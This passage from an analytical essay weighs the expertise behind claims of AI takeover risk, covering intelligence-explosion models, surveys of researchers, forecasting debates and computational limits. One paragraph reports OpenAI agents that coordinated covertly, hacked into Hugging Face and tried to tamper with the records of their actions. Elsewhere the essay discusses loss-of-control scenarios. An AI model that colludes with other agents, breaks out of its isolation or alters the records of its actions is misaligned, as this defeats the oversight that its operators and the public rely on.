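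The mechanism is a loop. AI systems do a growing share of AI research, which amounts to a larger research workforce, and that workforce produces better AI systems. On the other side, discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. A number called the returns to research effort, *r*, expresses the balance. In a simplified version of the model, AI software becomes 2^*r* times as efficient whenever the total amount of research ever done doubles. Once AI does all the research, the workforce also becomes 2^*r* times as large. The next doubling requires twice as much work, so the time it takes, compared with the one before, is

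2 / 2^*r* = 2^(1 − *r*)

Every doubling takes equally long if *r* is 1, and each is quicker than the last if *r* is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates of *r* for three subfields of AI are between 1.2 and 1.9. At those values, each doubling in this simplified version would take between 54 and 87 per cent as long as the previous one. Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if *r* stayed at these levels and no other bottleneck appeared.

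Other bottlenecks may well appear. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and on the limited data available, an explosion driven by software alone seems impossible if those tests must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether the tests must grow that way. They also lack direct evidence on how much progress would be held back by slow processes, such as training runs, which can take three months or more.

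An economist can assess the formula at least as well as an AI engineer can. Pachocki and Clark's advantage is access to data, much of which exists only inside the companies. The paper reports, for example, that AI's share of the code approved at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. That figure comes from an Anthropic report that Clark co-wrote, so his co-authorship of the later paper is not independent confirmation. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider paying for outside measurement and requiring standard reports from the companies, which would mean outsiders no longer had to rely on the developers' word.

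Loss of control is one of three dangers the paper discusses, along with change too fast for society to adapt to and a collapse of the checks on powerful states and companies. Its main example is a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, coordinated through a makeshift message board, hacked into the company and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations, investigated the case. The paper presents the step from such an incident to lasting control over humanity as a possibility. More capable systems "might" form networks that people could not easily contain, and this "could potentially" end in human extinction.

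### Skill in building and skill in safety

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that established AI researchers are often the wrong experts. They usually specialise in one branch, such as computer vision, which does not make them experts in others, including AI safety. He compares them to someone who knows everything about cement but not where to put a building's emergency exits. Some of the researchers Kruel approached evidently agreed, as they declined to answer, saying they did not know enough about the subject.

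If Yampolskiy is right, outsiders should ask safety researchers instead. But people who see no danger rarely make a career of preventing it, so a field devoted to AI risk will contain mostly worried people whether or not the risk is large. Yampolskiy defines sceptics as people who doubt the AI safety community's consensus, but that consensus would be better evidence if people had joined the community before forming an opinion. AI developers are also self-selected, because someone who expects AI to kill everyone has a reason not to help build it.

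For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts and acknowledged that all of them were already at least somewhat persuaded that AI is dangerous, but they disagreed about how. Seven accepted, to some degree, the story in which an AI with the wrong goals takes over, while two explicitly rejected it. Others worried more about extreme inequality or the collapse of institutions. The sample lacks some of the most pessimistic people in the field, because nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available. An outsider who knows that experts agree AI is dangerous can therefore conclude little about whether the danger is likely to take the form of a takeover.

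### Field's survey of AI experts

Severin Field tested part of Yampolskiy's argument by asking AI experts what they knew about safety research as well as what they believed. He says earlier surveys, including the much larger ones by AI Impacts, had not asked about that knowledge. He emailed about 1,090 people and got 111 responses, roughly 10 per cent. Most of the people he contacted had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He also wrote to around 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and participants in the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which funded the survey and supplied most of its safety researchers. About 66 per cent of respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry, 9 per cent in AI safety and 8 per cent elsewhere.

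The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents rated their familiarity with four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety, and said how soon people should build AGI. They also rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), then rated them again after reading one of four short passages chosen at random. Field based the statements on common objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI researchers. The table gives some of the first ratings, with averages for each profession.

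| Statement | Share agreeing | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
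| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found two clusters of opinion. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to believe it would have no goals of its own, that people could switch it off and that talk of catastrophe was overblown. They also wanted AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected drives such as self-preservation to emerge and wanted more caution. These are correlations between answers, and many respondents don't fit neatly into either cluster. Since 77 per cent thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 per cent thought such risks were overstated, at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

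The differences between professions are based on ratings from very few people. Every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements.

Many respondents did not know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of intelligent systems to pursue certain sub-goals, such as staying switched on, whatever their main goal is. Some 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21 per cent knew it fairly well or well. (Field's abstract wrongly says that 21 per cent had heard of it at all.) Similarly, 58 per cent were unfamiliar with scalable oversight, which means methods of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. But 41 per cent were just as unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a specialised topic within machine learning, so narrow specialisation may explain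 part of the unfamiliarity with AI safety terms.

Respondents who were more familiar with AI safety concepts tended to be more concerned. Among those who knew scalable oversight fairly well or well, 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Respondents more familiar with instrumental convergence were also less inclined to think catastrophic risks are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Field describes the link between unfamiliarity and lack of concern as strong, but a correlation of that size accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in answers.

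Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting its premises. That would help Yampolskiy's case, but the survey can't establish it. Reading about instrumental convergence may make people worry, or worried people may read about it, much as people who believe in astrology are more likely to know its technical terms, and both may be true.

The mix of people in the sample could also produce most of the correlation. If safety researchers make up a fraction *p* of the respondents, the gap between them and everyone else contributes

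*p*(1 − *p*) × *Δx* × *Δy* / (*σx* × *σy*)

where *Δx* is the gap in average familiarity, *Δy* the gap in average agreement, and *σx* and *σy* are the standard deviations, which measure how widely the answers spread. For the statement about overstated risks, Field's figures imply a *Δy* of about −1.7 and a *σy* of 1.19. Suppose that safety researchers were 8 per cent of the sample and scored 2.5 points higher on familiarity, with a *σx* of 1.3. The formula then gives −0.20, nearly the whole correlation, even if knowing the term made no difference to anyone's opinion within either group.

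The reading passages came closer to an experiment, because Field assigned them at random. They included a summary of the danger by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, and a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little for Field to be confident that the passages had any effect. This counts somewhat against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments, although people learn much less from a few minutes' reading than from studying the literature. One respondent compared a passage's case for rapid progress to Kurzweil's extrapolation of transistor counts, which suggests that this respondent had already met such arguments and rejected them.

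Field acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond, and only 87 of the 111 respondents reached the final third of the survey. The survey is useful evidence that many AI researchers have not studied the arguments about takeover, but much weaker evidence that studying them would change their minds.

### What builders gain from each answer

Yampolskiy also argues that builders have a conflict of interest. Their salaries, share options and reputations depend on developing AI without obstruction, so they have reason to resist the idea that it needs regulation. He compares the industry to tobacco companies, which assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe.

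A builder with such an interest has a reason not to give warnings, so a warning from them is stronger evidence than a reassurance. Suppose a builder would call AI safe 95 per cent of the time if it were safe and 80 per cent if it were dangerous, and would otherwise warn that it is dangerous. A reassurance then multiplies the odds that AI is safe by 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2, while a warning multiplies the odds that it is dangerous by 0.20 / 0.05, or 4.

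This calculation overstates the weight of builders' warnings if builders also gain from sounding the alarm. A company that describes its product as powerful enough to transform civilisation is also advertising it to investors, customers and recruits. *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (Axios, August 2026) reported that leading developers believed AI had reached the threshold of the singularity, when machines begin to speed up their own evolution. Suppose a builder would issue a warning 40 per cent of the time if AI were safe and 50 per cent if it were dangerous. The warning would then raise the odds of danger by a factor of only 1.25.

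People who build AI gain more obviously from claims that it is powerful than from claims that it could cause extinction, which invite regulation. But regulation can help a company if it burdens rivals more. Chan and colleagues themselves warn that badly designed rules could let a government slow down every company except one it favours. Safety researchers are not neutral either, since their grants and jobs depend on other people taking the danger seriously.

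Motives are hard to see, but outsiders can look at what the people giving a warning would have to give up. Signing a one-sentence statement in 2023 committed the companies' founders to nothing. The 2026 paper proposes that governments consider independent evaluation of AI systems even before companies use them internally, and limits on how much the systems' abilities may grow in a given period. These rules would constrain the employers of several of its authors, but only if governments adopted them.

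A change of mind can also be informative. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Christiano had long believed AI would take off fairly gradually and people would make it safe. In September 2026 he said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. A fixed temperament cannot explain this change, but he announced it while joining OpenAI's non-profit safety team, which gives readers some reason for caution.

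Bengio frames the question in a way that gives such interests less influence. His *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* suggests that people ask themselves about better-defined events that could lead to catastrophe one after another, rather than try to predict catastrophe directly. He addresses his poll to policy experts as well as AI experts. Outside laboratories may be able to test builders' claims about some of these events, whatever the builders stand to gain.

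## The view that no field yet has this expertise

If people divide the question into smaller events, as Bengio suggests, somebody still has to combine the answers. In September 2021 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Timelines* that no profession knows how to do this. He was forecasting the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. He put the chance of it at more than 10 per cent by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. A forecast of takeover has to estimate when transformative AI will arrive and much else, so his argument applies at least as strongly to takeover.

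### No consensus, and no field to produce one

Karnofsky relied on reports that drew on different kinds of knowledge. One estimated the cost of training an AI model as big as a human brain, which takes neuroscience as well as computing. Another estimated the chances of building such AI using only how long people had been trying and with how much effort, which is a problem in the philosophy of probability. A third used economic history to judge whether the world economy could start growing by more than 30 per cent a year. No job or credential covers all of this. Karnofsky particularly objected to relying on AI researchers alone, which he compared to letting solar-energy or oil companies forecast climate change. Such companies have some of the relevant knowledge, but building a technology is a different activity from forecasting.

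Karnofsky also doubted that AI forecasting is suited to being an academic field. Political scientists study how governments and voters interact, but other people build the models that predict the next election. Similarly, economists explain recessions, while traders bet on prices. Superforecasters may have the most relevant skills, though they have mostly practised them on short-range questions. He conceded in a footnote that climate science is an academic field that invests a lot in forecasting, so a field of AI forecasting might still develop.

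If no such field exists, an outsider can learn little from the lack of an expert consensus. The lack of a consensus counts against a claim only if experts would probably have reached one had the claim been true. If hundreds of specialists study a claim for a living and still don't accept it, their reluctance is evidence against it, but if hardly anyone studies it, there would probably be no consensus even if it were true. The lack of consensus would be stronger evidence if capable people had looked at the arguments and found them too silly to answer, which Karnofsky admitted might have happened.

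He gave several reasons for not waiting until a field matures, the first of which was time. He asked readers to imagine that greenhouse gas emissions had begun to rise only recently and that climate science did not exist. Waiting decades for the field to develop before cutting emissions, he argued, would be a very bad idea. By his own estimates, someone who waited fifteen years for a field of AI forecasting would run a risk of more than one in ten that transformative AI arrived first. The argument is partly circular, because checking those estimates would be the job of such a field, but it doesn't depend much on them. Even the most conservative of his quantitative reports gave an 8 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036. A risk of that size is a good reason to prepare, though it does not show how confident anyone should be.

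Karnofsky also thought that publicity was the best way to find out whether he was wrong, because a better-known hypothesis attracts better critics. He and his colleagues had first talked to AI researchers and economists, but could not state their case precisely enough for anyone to criticize it. So they wrote it up in technical reports and paid for outside reviews, and he thought it held up. But publicity also attracts supporters, and a foundation that makes grants to people who take an idea seriously may end up with more supporters than critics.

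His last reason was that people who ignore every claim that lacks a consensus will never notice anything important early. This is true, but they also avoid many false alarms.

Karnofsky agreed with sceptics that the discussion was small, homogeneous and insular. He had sometimes felt that it resembled a story clever people were telling themselves, with charts, about their own place in history. He accepted "some risk of self-delusion and insularity" in order to act in time, and thought the worry was a good reason to search hard for flaws in the hypothesis before accepting it. He thought people should stop treating the lack of consensus as decisive only if they had searched as far as was practical and found no other objection. But members of an insular group are badly placed to tell whether they have searched hard enough.

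### A review from outside the foundation

In June 2022 two readers, Grilo and Holm, published such a search, *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*. They wrote it for a contest in red-teaming, the practice of deliberately looking for weaknesses in someone's work. They compared Karnofsky's forecast with the three sources that gave probabilities by date. The table shows their readings, with Karnofsky's own reading of the third source for 2060.

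| Source | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's overall forecast | over 10% | about 50% | about 67% |
| Survey of AI researchers | 25% | 49% | 69% |
| Cost of training a brain-sized model | 18% | over 50% | 80% |
| Time and effort spent so far | 8% | 13% | 18% |

They found his forecast reasonable, but faulted him for not explaining how he got his numbers from the sources. They also found his definition too vague for anyone to check the forecast against events. The sources had defined their targets differently. In the cost study, the target was AI that would raise world economic growth to 20 or 30 per cent a year, and in the survey it was machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people.

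To test the forecast, Grilo and Holm fitted a probability curve to each source and combined the curves in several ways. In some combinations, they weighted each source by one over its variance, so that a narrow forecast counted for more than a wide one. The cost study got 65 per cent of the weight, the survey 30 and the study of time and effort 5. The time-and-effort forecast was therefore about 3.6 times as spread out as the cost forecast (65/5 = 13 ≈ 3.6²). This rule works well for repeated measurements with accurate error bars, but it gives too much weight to a forecast that is narrow because its author was overconfident. With equal weights, the three sources average 56 per cent for 2100, compared with Karnofsky's two-thirds.

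The weights given to the sources matter less than the judgement that went into each one. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the cost study, thought that any probability from about 2 to 45 per cent by 2036 could be defensible. No forecaster has the feedback needed to choose a figure within that range.

Six of the nine works that Karnofsky cited came from his own foundation. Grilo and Holm suggested adding others and asked whether he had missed research in Chinese. They judged the outside reviewers credible from their jobs and institutions, but did not analyse what the reviewers had written. That is a weak check if Karnofsky is right, because no job or institution would then mark someone as an expert in this area. The people they listed included Robin Hanson and several researchers already working on AI risk, which fits the complaint that the discussion was insular.

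They also asked whether publishing such forecasts could do harm, because developers who expect human-level AI soon may cut back on safety to win a race. They thought Karnofsky's forecast would more likely have the opposite effect. His median was 2060, later than the median on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, which was 2055 when he published and 2040 by May 2022.

Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic, the kind of company he compared to an oil producer. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he lists 39 projects he would like to see. According to the interview's introduction, the field once mostly theorised, with little feedback, and now has plenty of concrete work with clear goals. A field of AI safety is therefore forming, but its members learn from experiments on existing systems, which gives them little practice in long-range forecasting.

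### The case for historians and philosophers

In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Mark Fisher and John Severini, of Georgetown University's government department, make a similar complaint from the humanities. They argue that people who debate whether AI will transform society disagree less about the technology than about history and how technologies change over time. Technical training gives nobody authority on those subjects. Yet less than two weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, cited the developers' warnings as a reason for global action. Hinton has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and called himself "mildly depressed".

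Fisher and Severini sort participants in the debate into transformationalists, who expect AI to remake society, and sceptics, who doubt it. Both must take a position on whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether innovation will speed up, hold steady or stall. Fisher and Severini use historical cases to show how much people assume when they answer these questions.

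The earliest example is Henry Adams, an American historian. In 1904 he noticed that coal output kept doubling and derived from it a "Law of Acceleration". He later extended the law to human thought and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Belief in runaway progress is therefore older than computers and does not depend on knowing anything about them. His failed date is less relevant to present forecasts, because he extrapolated from coal and others extrapolate from measured abilities of AI.

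Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, wrote in 1983 that a technological singularity was coming and that the process that would cause it could not yet be predicted and was "not important". In 1993 he added that people would compete to build superintelligence because the first to succeed would gain so much. Fisher and Severini take this addition to show that the prediction rests partly on a theory of human society. It also shows how the belief can reinforce itself, since governments and companies that think such machines are inevitable will race to build them.

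Kurzweil and his critic Theodore Modis disagreed about the shape of a curve. Modis holds that growth under competition follows an S-curve, which rises slowly at first, is steepest halfway up and flattens as it nears a ceiling *K*:

*f*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *t*₀ is the moment when growth reaches half the ceiling, and *r* is the initial growth rate. Long before *t*₀, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the formula is almost the same as the exponential *K*e^(*r*(*t* − *t*₀)). When the S-curve has reached a tenth of its ceiling, the exponential is only 11 per cent higher, a gap that noisy data can easily hide. By the halfway point it is twice as high. Someone with only early data therefore can't work out the ceiling from them and has to rely on other evidence or assumptions. Kurzweil accepted that each technology levels off but expected a new one to take over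 every time.

Modis's forecast of internet use shows that sceptics make assumptions too. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72 per cent. In the United States it is now about 92 per cent and still rising. Modis had called the forecast notional, but if the method could set the ceiling too low for a quantity that cannot exceed 100 per cent, it deserves little trust when used to forecast the whole future of technology.

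The philosopher Nick Bostrom rejected both Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and used surveys of experts instead. Fisher and Severini object that many of the people surveyed may have absorbed the same arguments, in which case the survey results would be the old extrapolations restated as expert opinion. About 68 per cent of respondents came from conferences run by the people who created the polls. Fisher and Severini consider their explanation likely but not proven, and testing it would require asking the respondents for their reasons.

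Fisher and Severini's last case points towards slower progress. Economists have estimated that research productivity, the amount of progress per unit of research effort, halves about every 13 years, so research effort has to grow by about 5.5 per cent a year to keep progress steady. Fisher and Severini call this a problem for transformationalists, who on their account should expect productivity to double. But an intelligence explosion does not require productivity to double. The economists measured research done by people. In the model that Chan and colleagues used, progress can accelerate once AI does the research, even as discoveries get harder.

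Fisher and Severini conclude that anyone who expects human-level AI soon must defend a demanding set of assumptions, including continued exponential progress. This overstates what they must defend, because slow progress would be enough if AI is already close to human level. A takeover also does not depend on whether a machine has what philosophers would call genuine intelligence, so long as it can plan and act effectively.

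Fisher and Severini want more philosophers of history, science and technology, epistemologists and political theorists in the debate. These specialists could notice, for example, that a survey repeats an assumption it appears to test. There is less reason to expect good dates or probabilities from them, since a historian gets no more feedback on forecasts for 2060 than an engineer does. Fisher and Severini also partly blame universities. They argue that academics in the disciplines best placed to discuss long-term technological change often dismissed the subject, which left it to outsiders who did not have to satisfy academic reviewers.

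### Being early and being reliable

Yudkowsky is the best-known of those people. He has no conventional credentials in AI, but he was arguing about its dangers years before most academics were, including in his exchange with Aaronson. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel (2022) named him and Bostrom as the people most responsible for developing and popularising concern about AI risk. Garfinkel, then a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, accepted that Yudkowsky had probably thought about the subject for longer than anyone else, but argued that his estimates deserved no more weight than those of any other intelligent person who had spent a lot of time on it.

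By 2022 Yudkowsky was saying that misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with what people want, was virtually certain to kill everyone, and that people could only hope to "die with dignity". His essay saying this contained little new argument but alarmed many readers. Garfinkel took their alarm as a sign that they were deferring to Yudkowsky, who had not asked them to and had often warned against deferring too much. Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-middle single-digit percentage.

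Garfinkel examined Yudkowsky's earlier predictions. Up to 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, to arrive by 2010 and to cause human extinction unless superintelligence came first. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass people, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, he pictured a few programmers in a basement finding a deep insight and writing an AI that rewrites its own code, without needing much computing power. Hanson put more weight on computing power and data, which have since proved central to progress. But Hanson also praised Cyc, a project to write common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, which Garfinkel calls a dead end.

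His other examples depend more on disputed judgements. Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky had treated early arguments for AI risk as nearly conclusive when they still had large gaps, and had relied too heavily on a theorem about rational choice to predict how AI would behave. He also thought Yudkowsky had never publicly taken this mixed record into account. Yudkowsky had disowned his work from before 2003, but Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky's account of those mistakes was mainly about why he had been slow to see the danger of AI.

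Garfinkel called the examples cherry-picked, which limits what they can show. If someone made 40 bold predictions, each with a 70 per cent chance of being right, that would be an excellent record, but the chance that a critic could find at least six failures would still be above 99 per cent. The number of failures on such a list is therefore almost worthless as evidence. The direction of the errors is better evidence, because several of the failed predictions were of sudden and dramatic change. The nanotechnology forecast also closely resembles the later one about AI. When a commenter compared the nanotechnology forecast to a silly school essay, Garfinkel replied that few people of that age start an organisation and spend years of their working lives on such a belief.

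The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected to the essay's method. He argued that forecasting in a new area is very different from forecasting next year's events, that anyone who attempts it will have a mixed track record, and that most people with cleaner records have never made a big claim. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident. After correcting for that, he would still give the general direction of Yudkowsky's views more weight than almost anyone else's, because he thought the main use of deference is to decide which ideas to take seriously. As evidence, he noted that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, had moved towards Yudkowsky's position over the previous decade. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because they may have moved partly out of deference to Yudkowsky, in which case it counts his opinion twice.

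Garfinkel accepted Ngo's case that Yudkowsky was an unusually original thinker, but replied that it still mattered whether the chance of everyone dying soon was 5 per cent or 99 per cent.

Rohin Shah, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, explained that a researcher looking for ideas can ignore the exact probability that AI will kill everyone, but someone spending money cannot. If that probability is *p*, preventing a pandemic that would end humanity is worth only 1 − *p* times as much as it would be otherwise. Half the value remains if *p* is 50 per cent, and a twentieth if it is 95 per cent. At 99.99 per cent, a figure that Shah had heard attributed to Yudkowsky only at second hand, a ten-thousandth remains, so a funder who adopted that figure would stop funding pandemic prevention.

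Ngo replied that nobody should adopt one person's estimates on each question separately. He would give each outlook a share of influence and let it count most in the decisions its holders consider most important. Yudkowsky's outlook might then shape how safety researchers are trained without diverting all the money set aside for pandemics. Shah found this reasonable, but pointed out that somebody still has to set the shares, and that raising one from 10 to 20 per cent doubles that outlook's funding. Past predictions are relevant to setting the shares, so Ngo's proposal only reduces the need for a track record.

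After the discussion, Garfinkel conceded that he had not supported his main claim well enough and that he might drop the example about rational choice. He still held that the first person to take an idea seriously is not necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. The first person to take seriously the theory that COVID escaped from a laboratory, for example, need not be the most reliable guide to it now. Garfinkel would generally defer somewhat more to pioneers because they have had longer to think. But a pioneer may also be attached to the idea, or may have been early only because they were more confident than the evidence justified. People who were persuaded later have at least shown that they can change their minds. His example was Karnofsky, who had publicly dismissed AI risk before he took it up, and then published an analysis of why he had been wrong.

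Pioneers also look better in hindsight because people remember the alarm that others came to share. Yudkowsky raised early alarms about nanotechnology and AI, and the nanotechnology prediction had not come true by the deadline it set. On AI, Aaronson conceded in September 2026 that Yudkowsky had recognised the greatest challenge of their lifetimes. The idea that AI could rapidly speed up its own development also has more support, since Chan and colleagues now consider it possible, but they are describing companies with enormous computing power, not a few programmers in a basement. Neither Aaronson's concession nor this added support does much to settle whether the chance of extinction is 5 per cent or 95 per cent.

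## What physics and the theory of computation have shown about limits

A proof that no machine can surpass people would rule out a takeover by machines that do, whatever chance of extinction people now estimate. Physicists and theoretical computer scientists know of limits on what any machine can do. Some writers have concluded from these limits that human-level AI is impossible or hopelessly far off, and others that nobody could contain a superintelligence. None of these arguments has established a barrier in principle. Usually the underlying theorem is sound, but it covers all possible programs or data sets taken together and need not hold for the particular kind to which the writer applies it.

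### The energy that computing needs

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, calculated the minimum energy a computer must use to erase one bit, a unit of memory that holds either 0 or 1. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whatever it held before.

Beforehand the bit could be in either of two states, and afterwards it can be in only one. If a system could equally well be in any of *W* states, its entropy is *k* ln *W*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Erasure therefore lowers the bit's entropy by

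*k* ln 2 − *k* ln 1 = *k* ln 2

By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the bit loses. Heat *Q* flowing into surroundings at absolute temperature *T* raises their entropy by *Q*/*T*. Hence *Q*/*T* ≥ *k* ln 2, or

*Q* ≥ *kT* ln 2

At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, erasing one bit takes at least about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A device running on the brain's 20 watts could therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

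Comparing this limit with the brain requires estimates of how much computing the brain does and how many bits each operation erases. In a 2020 report, Carlsmith relied most on estimates between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations a second, and thought 10¹⁵ more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software. The circuits that multiply two numbers contain a great many switches, so each operation might erase 1,000 bits. At that rate, the limit allows 7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second on 20 watts, which is 7,000 times Carlsmith's middle figure and 70 times his upper one. If each operation erased only one bit, the limit would allow a thousand times as many operations.

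Existing chips use far more energy than Landauer's limit requires. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, does about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second on 700 watts. If each operation again erases 1,000 bits, the chip uses about 240,000 times the minimum energy. It also uses 35 times the brain's power for roughly the number of operations that Carlsmith thought sufficient. The brain may therefore still be more efficient, but a machine can use more than 20 watts, and large data centres draw hundreds of megawatts. Landauer's limit also applies only to erasure. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle avoid erasing anything if it keeps enough records to run its steps backwards.

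The speed of light also limits machines, but again the limit is far above what the brain reaches. The fastest nerve signals travel at about 100 metres a second, so they take a millisecond to cross 10 centimetres of brain. In that time, light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres.

Physics therefore leaves ample room above the brain.

### Universal machines and incomprehensible minds

In 1936 Alan Turing described an abstract computer, now called a Turing machine, that works on an endless tape of symbols. At each step it reads one symbol, writes a symbol, changes state and moves one place along the tape, with each action determined by the symbol it read and its current state. Turing proved that one such machine, called a universal machine, can simulate any other. Given a tape containing a description of another machine and that machine's input, it produces the same result as the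 other machine would. An ordinary laptop is universal in this sense, except that its memory is finite. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which nearly all computer scientists accept but nobody can strictly prove, a Turing machine can compute anything that any step-by-step procedure can.

If a computer can simulate the physical processes in a brain, then a computer with enough memory and the right program can do whatever the brain does, so human-level machines are possible. This argument relies on an assumption about physics, that such a simulation can be done, and it does not show how to find the program.

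Universality was also why Aaronson doubted, in 2008, that future AI could be as incomprehensible to people as people are to dogs. Universal machines differ in speed but not in what they can compute, and he compared the idea of such an AI to the mistaken expectation that some model of computation lies as far beyond Turing machines as they lie beyond finite automata, which have only a small fixed memory. He granted that a person who thought ten thousand times faster than the rest of us would be impressive, but wrote that slower people could still understand what had happened by "playing it in extreme slow motion".

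A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can carry out any program by hand, but only very slowly. At one operation a second, it would take about 32 million years to reproduce one second's work by a machine that does 10¹⁵ operations a second. Following the steps also doesn't guarantee understanding, since a child can learn long division by rote without knowing why it works. Aaronson's argument counts against the claim that some thoughts are beyond every possible human, however patient, but it is little help to a supervisor who has to judge a machine's plans before it acts. A mind running ten thousand times faster than a human one would do a year's thinking in 53 minutes.

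### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

The universality argument for human-level machines fails if the brain does something that no computer can. The philosopher John Lucas, in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose, in books of 1989 and 1994, used a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 to argue that mathematicians do this.

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules that a computer can apply mechanically. For any formal system *F* that covers basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence *G* of arithmetic that is true exactly when *F* does not prove *G*. If *F* did prove *G*, a computer could check the proof, so *F* could also prove that such a proof exists. That contradicts *G*, so *F* would be inconsistent. Therefore, if *F* is consistent, it does not prove *G*, and *G* is true.

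Lucas and Penrose applied this to people roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that some program *F* can establish everything that a human mathematician can.
2. The mathematician examines *F*, constructs *G* and sees by Gödel's reasoning that *G* is true.
3. *F* cannot prove *G*.
4. The mathematician has therefore established something that *F* cannot, which contradicts the first step, whichever program one chose.

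*Paradigms for computation*, an essay on the history of computation, quotes Penrose's conclusion that mathematicians do not use "a knowably sound calculation procedure" to find out what is true. It places him among many intelligent people who inferred from Gödel's theorems that computers would never do certain things. The argument still has supporters, and *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) uses it as part of a case against both the computational theory of mind and artificial general intelligence.

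Most logicians reject the second step. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that *if* *F* is consistent, then *G* is true, and *F* can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that *G* is true, the mathematician has to know that *F* is consistent. There may be good grounds to believe this for a short list of familiar axioms, but nobody could be sure of it for a program as complicated as a mathematician's mind. Penrose's word "knowably" leaves open the possibility that people use a sound procedure without being able to tell that it is sound.

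Mathematicians might also use an algorithm that is not sound. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic before Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it. Gödel's theorem does not limit what an inconsistent system can prove, and a machine that guesses, errs and corrects itself does not have to behave like a fixed list of axioms. Penrose answered that he meant what mathematicians accept after they have corrected their mistakes. But that requires someone to know that the corrected results are consistent, which raises the original difficulty again.

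Even if the argument succeeded, it would do little to rule out a takeover. It would show that people can recognise the truth of certain peculiar sentences that a given machine cannot prove, but that machine might still write software or persuade officials at least as well as people do. And if brains use some unknown physical process, as Penrose believes, engineers might learn to use it too.

*Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) gives another impossibility argument, based on game theory. It counts an AI as superhuman only if no person outperforms it in any game. It then assumes that the person knows the AI's strategy and plays the best reply to it, while the AI cannot predict the person. Under those assumptions, the person wins a particular two-player game in either role, so no AI is superhuman. The proof may be valid, but its conclusion depends almost entirely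 on the assumptions. Anyone who can read an opponent's plans while hiding their own has a large advantage, and in a real conflict the AI might have that advantage. An AI could also lose one specially designed game and still win the contests that decide who holds power.

### Problems that may take too long

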